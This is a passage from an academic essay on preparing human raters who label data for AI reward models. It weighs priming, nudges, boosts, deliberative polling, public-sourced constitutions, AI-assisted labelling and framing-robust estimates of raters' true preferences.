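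Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that the shell distorts, so an economist who corrects the distortions should find those preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent.

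A customer in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first. To purify this preference, an economist must say which the customer would take if position had no effect. But the customer hasn't reasoned badly or misunderstood what cake is, and someone who reasoned perfectly might also want cake more after just seeing it. The customer may therefore have no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of their position.

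How far this criticism applies to raters depends on the item. A rater who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult has misread the sentence, whose correct reading doesn't depend on what the rater thinks or feels. But to find a rater's unbiased reaction to a joke about women drivers, a designer would have to remove the influence of the rater's stereotypes, upbringing and sense of humour, and it isn't clear what would remain to judge the joke. The designer will probably substitute their own idea of an unbiased answer.

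Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. A designer could apply this idea to a rater who believes names shouldn't matter in hiring but scores the same application lower under a Black name. The designer can see that these two attitudes conflict without imagining a perfect chooser.

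But coherence doesn't determine which attitude the rater should revise. The rater could raise the score or decide that the principle has exceptions. Most people would want to raise the score, but a designer who makes that decision for them is relying on a moral view about discrimination. The view is a good one, and the designer would do better to state it openly than to describe it as recovered from the raters.

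### Nudges and boosts

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) compares nudges with "boosts". A nudge steers people in a particular direction, while a boost builds their competence to make their own choices, for example by teaching them to read medical statistics. People can then use the skill or ignore it. A nudge's effect tends to end when the nudge does, whereas a skill should last. Boosts also need people's cooperation, so they are hard to give in secret.

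The usual ways of preparing raters fall in different places:

| Preparation | Nudge or boost? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Nudge | It makes one consideration prominent without teaching a skill that raters can use elsewhere |
| Rewording the question | Nudge | Its effect depends on the wording in front of the rater |
| Skills training | Boost, if raters may decide when to use the skill | If they lose work for ignoring the lesson, it is an instruction |
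| Factual briefing | Close to a boost, if it covers the facts that favour each answer | A one-sided selection of facts steers raters as priming does |

Lasting effects alone don't prove that training was a boost. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the raters who carried their rule over to a new game were the ones who had doubts about it. They had acquired a lasting habit, but it isn't clear that they had gained anything they wanted.

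Factual briefings can mislead even when every number is correct. Bovens pointed to an infographic that quantifies the benefits of breast cancer screening and might lead fewer people to take part, in which case better knowledge would work against a public health goal. Hertwig and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that the infographic is incomplete because it leaves out the rate of false positives, which are alarming results in people who don't have cancer. If a designer showed raters that infographic before they compared two answers about screening, the briefing would be accurate, but the omission would still influence the result.

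The exchange also suggests a way to tell whether a designer is boosting raters or nudging them. A company that boosts its raters by teaching them to read screening statistics has to accept their choice or overrule it openly if they then prefer an answer it dislikes. If it keeps rewriting the lesson until they give the answer it wanted, it is nudging them.

### Does telling people spoil the effect?

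If Bovens is right that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, a designer may have to choose between being honest with raters and getting the intended labels. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) tested Bovens's claim in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by combining 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones, with 15,855 participants in total. The disclosed nudges had slightly more effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations.

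That advantage may not be real. It fell slightly below zero under two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes, but was 0.40 under a third. In the studies that included a group without any nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. About 88% of the effects came from defaults, options that apply unless people choose otherwise, and only two effects came from field experiments. So disclosing a default seems to do little to weaken it, at least online, but the evidence doesn't establish much more.

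Priming a rater is more like what Bruns and colleagues call decision information, nudges that change which information people have or notice. They found only nine effects of such nudges on behaviour. Disclosing the nudge lowered those effects by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

Disclosure may even strengthen a nudge's effect. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent by choice* that people complied more with online defaults when the disclosure was voluntary. Bruns and colleagues suspect that some of the largest effects in their data came from disclosures that openly asked people to help the researchers. Raters have a stronger reason to help, because they depend on the designer for work. If priming still changed their labels after the designer had explained it, they might be cooperating without having been convinced, which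 should worry a designer who wants their own opinions.

A nudge can also work on people who have refused it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 UK citizens whether they consented to being nudged. Whatever people answered, the default was then set to donating to a charity of their choice. The default was as effective on those who had refused as on those who had consented, but it lowered welfare. A designer therefore can't take raters' compliance as a sign that they accept the method.

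### How strong are nudges?

In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got 0.04. For nudges that give information, they estimated 0.00, with strong evidence against any average effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the overall estimate rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of an effect.

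Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, although they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. They also stressed how much the effects of nudges vary. If publication bias is severe, 95% of effects would lie within about 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges would work very well and others would backfire badly. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different interventions is meaningless.

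Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread of true effects. Because 91% of the published effects are positive, this assumption implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. The same data could come from many weak positive effects and a few strong ones. A method that doesn't assume a bell shape estimates the average of the positive effects at 0.37. But that figure leaves out nudges that backfired, so designers can't use it to predict the effect of a nudge they haven't tested.

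Studies that leave less room for publication bias also find smaller effects than journals usually report. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes work by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government. Nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in those trials and by 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites an average effect size of 0.23 for studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance. The largest synthesis, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), covers incentives and boosts as well as nudges. Its average effect size falls from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication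 bias.

A standard approximation shows what these figures would mean for raters. It treats an effect of d as a change of πd/√3 in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer betting tips to a cautious answer, and a nudge pushes them towards caution:

| Estimate | d | Raters who would still prefer the tips |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 41% |
| Replication Index, positive effects only | 0.37 | 43% |
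| Studies registered in advance | 0.23 | 50% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | 0.04 | 58% |

Birch's paragraph, which cut the share from 60% to 40%, would therefore be an unusually strong nudge. The priming by Sap and colleagues was weaker. Its effects on judgments of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone were about 0.22 for dialect and 0.30 for race, and attention alone might have had a smaller effect.

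A small average effect is still not very reassuring, because a designer can try twenty paragraphs on small groups of raters and keep the one that moves them most. The variation in effects that frustrates policy-makers therefore helps a designer who wants a particular answer. Weak nudges also matter when raters are almost evenly divided. An effect of 0.04 would turn 51% support into 49%, reversing a label decided by majority vote.

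### When raters take the place of customers

A cafeteria director who puts the fruit first claims to help the customers who take it. When raters choose a cautious answer about betting, any benefit goes to the model's users, not the raters. Sunstein and Thaler's condition that people must be better off by their own judgment therefore has to apply to users, and primed raters' votes can't show whether users would consider themselves better off. If users do want a model that discourages betting, the designer can cite that as the reason for training it that way, without relying on the raters' votes.

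Freedom to choose otherwise also protects raters instead of the users who need protection. Raters can still pick the betting tips after reading Birch's paragraph, just as customers can pass over the fruit and take the cake. But a user who wants the tips gets a model that has already been trained. That user may be able to rephrase the request or switch to another product, but can't undo the influence by simply choosing differently, as a customer can.

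Nudges and ratings also serve different purposes. An employer that enrols staff in a pension plan by default has succeeded if more of them save for retirement. It doesn't need their enrolment to show what they think. If it announced that 90% of its staff had decided to save, it would mislead people, because many of them had done nothing. But reward models are trained on ratings as measurements of what people prefer, and even a harmless nudge that every rater knows about can spoil those measurements. The usual defences of nudging don't address this problem.

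The designer can partly justify shaping raters' judgments by their consent. Raters are paid adults who can agree to apply a company's rules, and someone who marks an answer as harmful "under this policy" keeps control of their own opinion about harm, so Hausman and Welch's worry about autonomy has little force in that case. It has more force when the designer primes raters without telling them, because agreeing to follow instructions doesn't mean agreeing to hidden influence. In either case, raters can't consent on behalf of the people who will use the model.

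Publicity is still necessary despite these differences, but the requirement has to be stricter. Birch might be willing to defend its gambling paragraph if asked, so it could satisfy the publicity principle in *Nudge*, but nobody will ask because its report never mentions the paragraph. To avoid laundering its responsibility, Birch has to publish what it did and how much the raters' choices changed. It also owes the raters an explanation. *Nudgeability* sets a stricter standard than *Nudge* for nudges in general, requiring that people know a nudge is present and what it is for, but a designer could meet that standard by informing only the raters.

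Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* considers the objection that nudging gives governments uncontrolled power over citizens, because nudges are harder to notice than taxes or bans. Schmidt replies that a government can avoid this if its nudges are transparent and under democratic control, and that public nudging can help contain the less visible influence of private companies. A company that trains an AI model can be transparent about its nudges, but it can't put them under democratic control by itself. So even if it publishes everything it does to its raters, its power to shape their judgments remains harder to justify than a public cafeteria's power to arrange the food.

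## Can information and deliberation make raters' judgments more legitimate?

A company can't put its nudges under democratic control, but it can borrow methods from democratic politics, such as giving people balanced information and time to discuss it before they decide. The case for this is that a considered judgment has a better claim to be followed than a first reaction. We wouldn't want a jury to vote before hearing the evidence, even if its members were chosen at random. For the same reason, Coyne's conditions for authority, a representative group and the company's consent, don't seem enough if the group doesn't know what it is deciding.

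On this view, raters don't start from a neutral position that preparation could corrupt. A rater who picks betting tips without knowing how bookmakers set their odds is poorly informed, and a model trained on that choice passes the mistake on to its users. First reactions deserve even less deference if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, many of them don't record a settled preference. A judgment is legitimate in this sense if people have reason to accept it even when they would have decided otherwise. Accuracy and a fair procedure both contribute to that.

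### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers go further and hold that what matters is the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, which they call informed or idealised preferences. A well-known version in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would do what we would want if we were better informed, thought more quickly and were "more the people we wished we were". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes and criticises this idea.

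The standard difficulty is that someone has to choose the idealising conditions, and that choice can settle the answer even when each condition sounds like an improvement in the person's thinking. Suppose a man regularly stakes $110 to win $100 on an even chance, so that he loses $5 per bet on average. If he learns this, he may stop, or he may decide that an exciting evening is worth $5. He is more likely to stop if the ideal conditions include a vivid sense of what debt does to families, and less likely if they include an equally vivid memory of his best win. A designer could also require the ideal chooser to have no compulsive desires, and then count the wish to bet as compulsive.

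Nobody lives under ideal conditions, so someone also has to guess what people would conclude under them. Klingefjord and colleagues object that an AI system doing the guessing would treat people as black boxes, and nobody could audit its conclusions. Real discussion falls well short of the ideal, but the participants report their own conclusions.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. It usually works like this:

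1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members.
2. They send participants a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Participants meet, often for a weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions to ask.
4. Experts or politicians who disagree with one another answer these questions in front of everyone.
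5. Participants answer the original survey again in private.

The organisers don't ask for a joint verdict, which reduces the pressure to agree. They can also give both surveys to a control group that doesn't attend.

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent four days near Dallas at an event called America in One Room, while 844 others only answered the surveys. Fishkin and three colleagues reported the results in 2021. Support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40% among Republicans, and support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83% to 59% among Democrats.

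The control group helps rule out news events as the cause, but it can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Participants may have learned from the briefing, or they may have wanted to seem reasonable to the strangers at their table. In the second case, a company would have little reason to prefer the later answers.

Critics also point out that the organisers choose the topics, word the proposals, write the briefing and invite the experts. A briefing can give two positions equal space and still leave out a third. The usual safeguard is an advisory board drawn from opposing sides, which checks the briefing for balance and accuracy. A board that included someone who enjoys a weekly bet would be unlikely to approve Birch's paragraph about ruined families.

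Such a board protects only the positions represented on it, and the organisers appoint its members. Unlike immigration, the question of how a chatbot should comfort a grieving user has no recognisable opposing camps to represent. Klingefjord and colleagues object more generally to briefing participants with material from experts chosen in advance, because this leaves no way to recognise expertise the organisers hadn't anticipated. As a further check, organisers could have two boards write separate briefings and randomly assign each participant to one of them. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of board probably hadn't determined the result.

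### Asking the public for principles

A four-day meeting can't cover the tens of thousands of comparisons that go into a reward model, so AI projects have tended to ask the public about general principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public supply the written principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which an AI model replaces some of the raters' work by comparing answers against those principles.

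The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter could have excluded a large minority, who may have had different worries about the technology.

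Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They didn't discuss the statements with one another. Before adding a statement, they had to vote on 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer. The organisers had started the list with 21 statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing principles, so the first contributors read all 21 before writing their own. Huang and colleagues think these starting statements made little difference to the final list, and found that people in pilots without examples were often confused.

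Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so. If a model could send email, the same statement would be a serious proposal about its values.

The organisers then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by "group-aware consensus":

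consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller. A statement would score 0.67 if 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with it, and 0.74 if 86% of each group agreed. Total support is about 86% in both cases, but only the second statement would have become a principle, because the cut-off was 0.723.

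*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the project as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a statement needs support from both groups to score well. But it protects only minorities that the software has identified as a group. If a minority made up a tenth of each group and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.81.

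Anthropic's existing principles contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas to keep the lists comparable. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They gave every principle equal weight and left the model to deal with conflicts between them.

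About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. They trained both on the same human feedback on helpfulness, so ordinary raters still influenced them. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

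People who compared the models noticed little difference. The only significant gap was small, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure both "harmfulness" and "harmlessness", so it isn't clear which model did better.

In a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model matched Americans' political views less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues suspect that its principles about impartiality made it decline more questions. People may want an impartial assistant rather than one that shares their opinions, so the lower match isn't necessarily a failure. But it means that a designer who copies people's opinions will build a different model from one who asks people how a model should behave.

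### Interviews and the "moral graph"

Voting on Polis requires little reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to encourage more by having GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to in responding, then wrote a "values card" that participants could edit. One card recommended looking for ways to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

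Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, the moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. Support accumulates along the arrows, so a value gains more when the value it was judged wiser than is itself highly ranked.

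About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The researchers also ran two exercises on Polis with similar samples, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every question relevant to legitimacy. But these ratings came from people who had just shared their thoughts with a chatbot that turned them into flattering prose. The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could judge the behaviour it would produce.

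The organisers' choices entered the process through their definition of a value. They define a value as what people attend to when making choices that matter to them for more than practical reasons, which excludes slogans and rules. If a participant says "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asks about personal experiences and what good thing the rule protects. In the researchers' example, a principle of following a religious leader becomes a wish to help the girl find people with more life experience. Someone who believes abortion is wrong whatever the girl decides may accept this as one of their values and still find that it leaves out their main objection. This could explain some of the agreement the researchers found on a divisive topic.

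The stories are a more obvious problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story about someone whose values changed in the opposite direction.

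To check whether the process recognised expertise, the researchers looked at about 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having or considering an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a direct count of votes. The researchers consider the PageRank result evidence that the method finds wisdom, but the difference between the two results also shows that the choice of formula could decide which value ranks first.

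OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself in an exercise it published in August 2025. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants. It found broad agreement and changed the document on some points of disagreement. The company decided which disagreements would lead to changes, so the participants supplied evidence of public opinion but had no authority over the result.

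### Asking raters to examine themselves

Raters can be prepared without being given any arguments. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to consider how their backgrounds affected their judgments. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with aspects of their identity and explained the connection.

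Hube and colleagues tested awareness reminders telling workers to guard against their own opinions. Reflexive annotation treats a rater's viewpoint as information worth recording, without telling anyone which answer is right. Some workers became more aware of what they didn't know. One white man wrote that he sometimes found it difficult to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. A Black woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English speakers could exclude people who spoke English perfectly as a second language.

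The exercise upset some workers. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one man described emotional memories of trying to fit in as a child, and a white woman said she felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she felt sure it would stay private. Other workers wrote almost nothing, and one gave only the word "Women" as an explanation. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back, though some of these workers may just have been in a hurry.

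A company might be able to afford the method. Workers took 32 minutes on average for the two texts and earned £9 an hour. At 16 minutes per item, judging each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model once would take 8,800 hours and cost about £79,000 in wages. Asking people to revisit painful experiences thousands of times is harder to justify than the expense, especially if they need the work and don't feel free to refuse.

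The study had no control group, and everyone completed the identity exercises before rating anything, so it can't show how reflection changed the ratings. The method also steered workers to some extent. Arzberger and colleagues wanted the early exercises to "prime workers to link identity to value judgments", and they deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. Nothing prompted a worker who thought the beauty advertisement was dishonest to say so. The list of identities may have influenced the explanations too. One woman wrote mainly about people who couldn't afford the products, but tagged her comment "Gender". A more open question would avoid this, but the researchers found in pilots that asking people to define their identities entirely for themselves risked overwhelming them.

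### Help from AI

Designers can also give raters information written by an AI model, which is much cheaper than a panel of experts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of such help on people checking factual statements by Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 statements their AI fact-checker was unsure about. The table shows how often raters were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

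| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed it even when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. The opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

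As raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped making a significant difference. By a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of statements had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A company that tested its assistance only once, on new raters, could keep using it after it had started to make raters less accurate.

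Other experiments are more encouraging about opposing arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. Before reading a debate between two copies of the same AI model, people chose the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. Afterward they did so 57.6% of the time, slightly better than chance. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, made no significant difference. Groups that combined their judgments in a weighted vote improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that result was far from statistically significant.

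*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that debate worked better than a single adviser when people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. The people who benefited most already held mainstream beliefs, so debate may do less to correct the least informed raters than designers hope.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias*, in which people consulted an AI model they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers first didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false. Time and access to evidence don't guarantee a considered judgment if people start by trusting the AI.

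All these studies had correct answers to compare with the raters' judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) instead had 410 crowdworkers identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, where several labels could be reasonable. Without help, a majority of raters chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When raters could see the suggestions, that figure rose to 81–87%, depending on the presentation. Telling raters the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase.

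The suggestions also changed the picture of the community that the data gave. In excerpts about COVID-19 vaccination, unassisted raters found four in which people said they had based their decision on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. GPT-4's agreement with the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4 hadn't changed. A company could cite the higher figure as evidence that its model shares people's judgment, even though the raters had partly copied the model. The raters might not alert anyone to the problem, because those who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

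Agreement among raters can be misleading in the same way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

Asking raters to decide before they see the AI's suggestion may reduce its influence. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants who had already labelled posts changed only about 16% of their labels after seeing an AI's suggestions, and about half of their final labels still differed from the AI's. Their task was different from that of Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers, so the order may not explain the whole gap in results. Asking raters first also gives the designer a record of what each rater thought before seeing the AI's suggestions.

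On questions of value, a designer could show raters AI-written arguments for both sides, like the briefing in a deliberative poll. The designer's own model would then determine what the two sides are and how well each is argued. Raters may never see a third position, so the designer would need outside reviewers to check the arguments, as an advisory board checks a poll's briefing.

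## How could an outsider tell correction from substitution?

Suppose Birch says its paragraph about gambling debts was a correction, because many raters hadn't realised how betting can ruin a family. A critic answers that Birch replaced the raters' opinion with its own. Both agree that 60% of raters chose the betting tips without the paragraph and 40% chose them after reading it. Those figures fit both accounts, so an outsider would need other evidence.

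| Check | What it can show | What it can't show | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave some raters unprepared (a control group) | How far the preparation changed the answers | Which answers are better | Yes, for instance Sap and colleagues |
| Prepare some raters in the opposite direction | How many raters would follow a push either way | Whether one of the pushes was justified | Partly: Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught two groups rival rules |
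| Compare items where raters could make the alleged error with items where they couldn't | Whether the preparation changed only the suspect judgments | Whether the new answers are right | A proposal |
| Ask again later | Whether the change outlasts the preparation | Whether raters learned something or formed a habit | Yes in psychology, for instance Lai and colleagues; a proposal for primed raters |
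| Tell raters what the preparation was for and let them revise | Whether they stand by their answers | Whether they are being frank with a company that pays them | A proposal |
| Compare the answers with a standard the designer didn't write | Whether the preparation brought raters closer to it | Whether the standard is right | Yes, mainly on factual questions, for instance Jain and colleagues |

Preparing raters in the opposite direction is a good way to separate emphasis from fact. A critic could write an equally vivid paragraph about people who enjoy a small weekly bet. If 75% of raters chose the tips after reading it, at least 35% of raters would be giving whichever answer their paragraph favoured, and Birch could hardly claim to have corrected them all. A preparation is more likely to be a correction when it has no truthful opposite. For example, nobody could write an honest note explaining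 that "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult in African American English.

The designer should say in advance which judgments ought to change if the alleged error is corrected. A briefing on dialect should make raters more lenient towards slang they had misunderstood, but not towards threats in the same dialect. If they excuse the threats too, they have probably learned to go easy on people who write in that dialect. Birch could test its own explanation by first asking raters what they know about gambling debts. If those who already knew the facts changed their judgments as much as those who didn't, the paragraph worked by drawing attention to debt rather than by teaching raters something new.

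Someone who has learned what a phrase means will usually still know it next week, whereas the effects of priming tend to fade. So a change that disappears overnight casts doubt on the claim that raters learned something. A lasting change proves less, because people who believed they were training an AI kept refusing unfair offers for days after they no longer had that reason to refuse.

Asking raters whether they endorse their new answers is difficult to do well. In Wu's experiment, people defended replies they had never chosen, so raters who are shown their answers may give fluent reasons for almost anything. It would be better to tell raters what the paragraph was for and how far it moved people, then have them judge the items again without a reminder of what they chose. An independent organisation should run this check after the company has paid the raters.

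One possible outside standard for betting advice is whether users who received either kind of answer say a month later that they are glad they did. Birch couldn't write that standard, but it could still influence the result through the survey's wording.

### What two percentages can reveal

Few datasets include all these checks, but an outsider can still learn something from the results of two differently prepared groups. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) worked out what can be inferred about people's preferences when some of their choices are swayed by a frame, meaning an irrelevant feature of the situation. This is hard because each person usually chooses only once, so nobody can see who would have chosen differently under another frame.

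In one example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. If they have to opt out, 65% do. The 40% who opt in went against the default, so they would presumably also allow it if permission were the default. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out would refuse either way. The other 25% follow the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, want to allow it.

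In general, let Y₁ be the share choosing an option under the frame that favours it, and Y₀ the share choosing it under the other frame. Then:

share among consistent choosers = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The frame affects what people choose but not what they prefer.
- Which frame a person meets is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the researcher assigns frames at random.
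- People who would choose the same option under both frames really prefer it.
- The frame pushes nobody in the opposite direction.

The race-priming study can illustrate this, though Sap and colleagues didn't analyse it this way. Unprimed workers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, and primed workers said so in 30.1%. The formula gives 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.575), so about 34% of the consistent judgments were "offensive". The answer depended on the priming in the remaining 12% of cases, which the method leaves undetermined. The share of all judgments that reflect a real view that the tweet is offensive could therefore be between 30.1% and 42.5%. This calculation counts "maybe" as "no" and assumes that the two groups of workers were alike.

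The range depends heavily on the assumption that nobody reacts against the frame. Some raters may have resented the instructions about race and marked more tweets as offensive in response. The true share among consistent judgments would then be below 34%, because such raters pull the estimate towards one half, and the limits for all judgments would widen to 0% and about 73%. Goldin and Reck show that without this assumption, most people could prefer the option that a majority rejects under both frames.

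People who are swayed by a frame may also have different preferences from people who answer consistently. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was related to whether they wanted to enrol. One remedy is to compare swayed and consistent people who are alike in other respects. Another is to vary something that makes people easier to sway without changing what they want, such as time pressure. A designer could give randomly chosen raters longer to decide and see how they answer when the frame influences them less. Someone who thinks that swayed raters have no real preference can skip this step and use only the consistent raters' answers.

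The analysis also shows that rotating the order of answers, though fair to both, makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer answer A, 20% firmly prefer B, and 20% pick whichever comes first. With the order rotated, A wins 70% of the votes, although 75% of raters with a firm view prefer it. The formula recovers the 75% from A's share of the votes in each position, which is 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second.

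Birch's figures give 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40), so raters whom the paragraph wouldn't move are evenly split. Replacing the unprimed group with one that read about enjoyable weekly bets, 75% of whom chose the tips, raises the estimated share who favor the tips to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. Each figure describes only the raters who would make the same choice under a particular pair of influences, so neither is the raters' true preference in any final sense. A designer who picks the pair can affect the answer.

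### When the preparation is relevant

The method can't determine whether something is a frame. Goldin and Reck imagine someone who chooses hot chocolate in one condition and ice cream in the other. If the conditions are winter and summer, the person isn't being inconsistent, because the weather is a good reason to want something different.

Explaining a dialect to raters may correct their judgments. If they need the explanation to understand a tweet, their answers without it are mistakes, and an estimate that treats both conditions as equally valid would preserve some of those mistakes. In that case the primed answer should count, which in the race-priming study is 30.1% rather than 34%. If the instructions worked only by making raters afraid to look prejudiced, the unprimed answer is the better one to use. The instructions probably did both, so neither figure is clearly right.

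Deciding which influences are relevant takes a value judgment. People disagree for moral reasons about whether an author's race should affect how offensive a word is, or whether ruined families should count in choosing betting advice. Birch could call its paragraph relevant information and insist that only the 40% matters, while a critic could call the paragraph a frame.

Another problem is that the method removes only the influence of the frame that researchers varied, so errors that raters make under both conditions remain. Someone who marks every tweet by a Black author as offensive, whatever the instructions, is consistent, so the formula counts that prejudice as a preference.

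### Reading values out of finished data

Outsiders often have only a finished dataset, with no control group and no record of how the designer prepared the raters. Several research teams have tried to infer from this kind of data which values a model trained on it would learn.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) defines seven groups of values, drawn from philosophy and related journals. Five researchers used them to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's public data. About 37% of the items concerned seeking information for some purpose, 31% concerned wisdom and knowledge, and 3% concerned justice and human or animal rights. The team then trained a classifier to label three whole datasets, and people who checked 500 of its results agreed with 84% of them.

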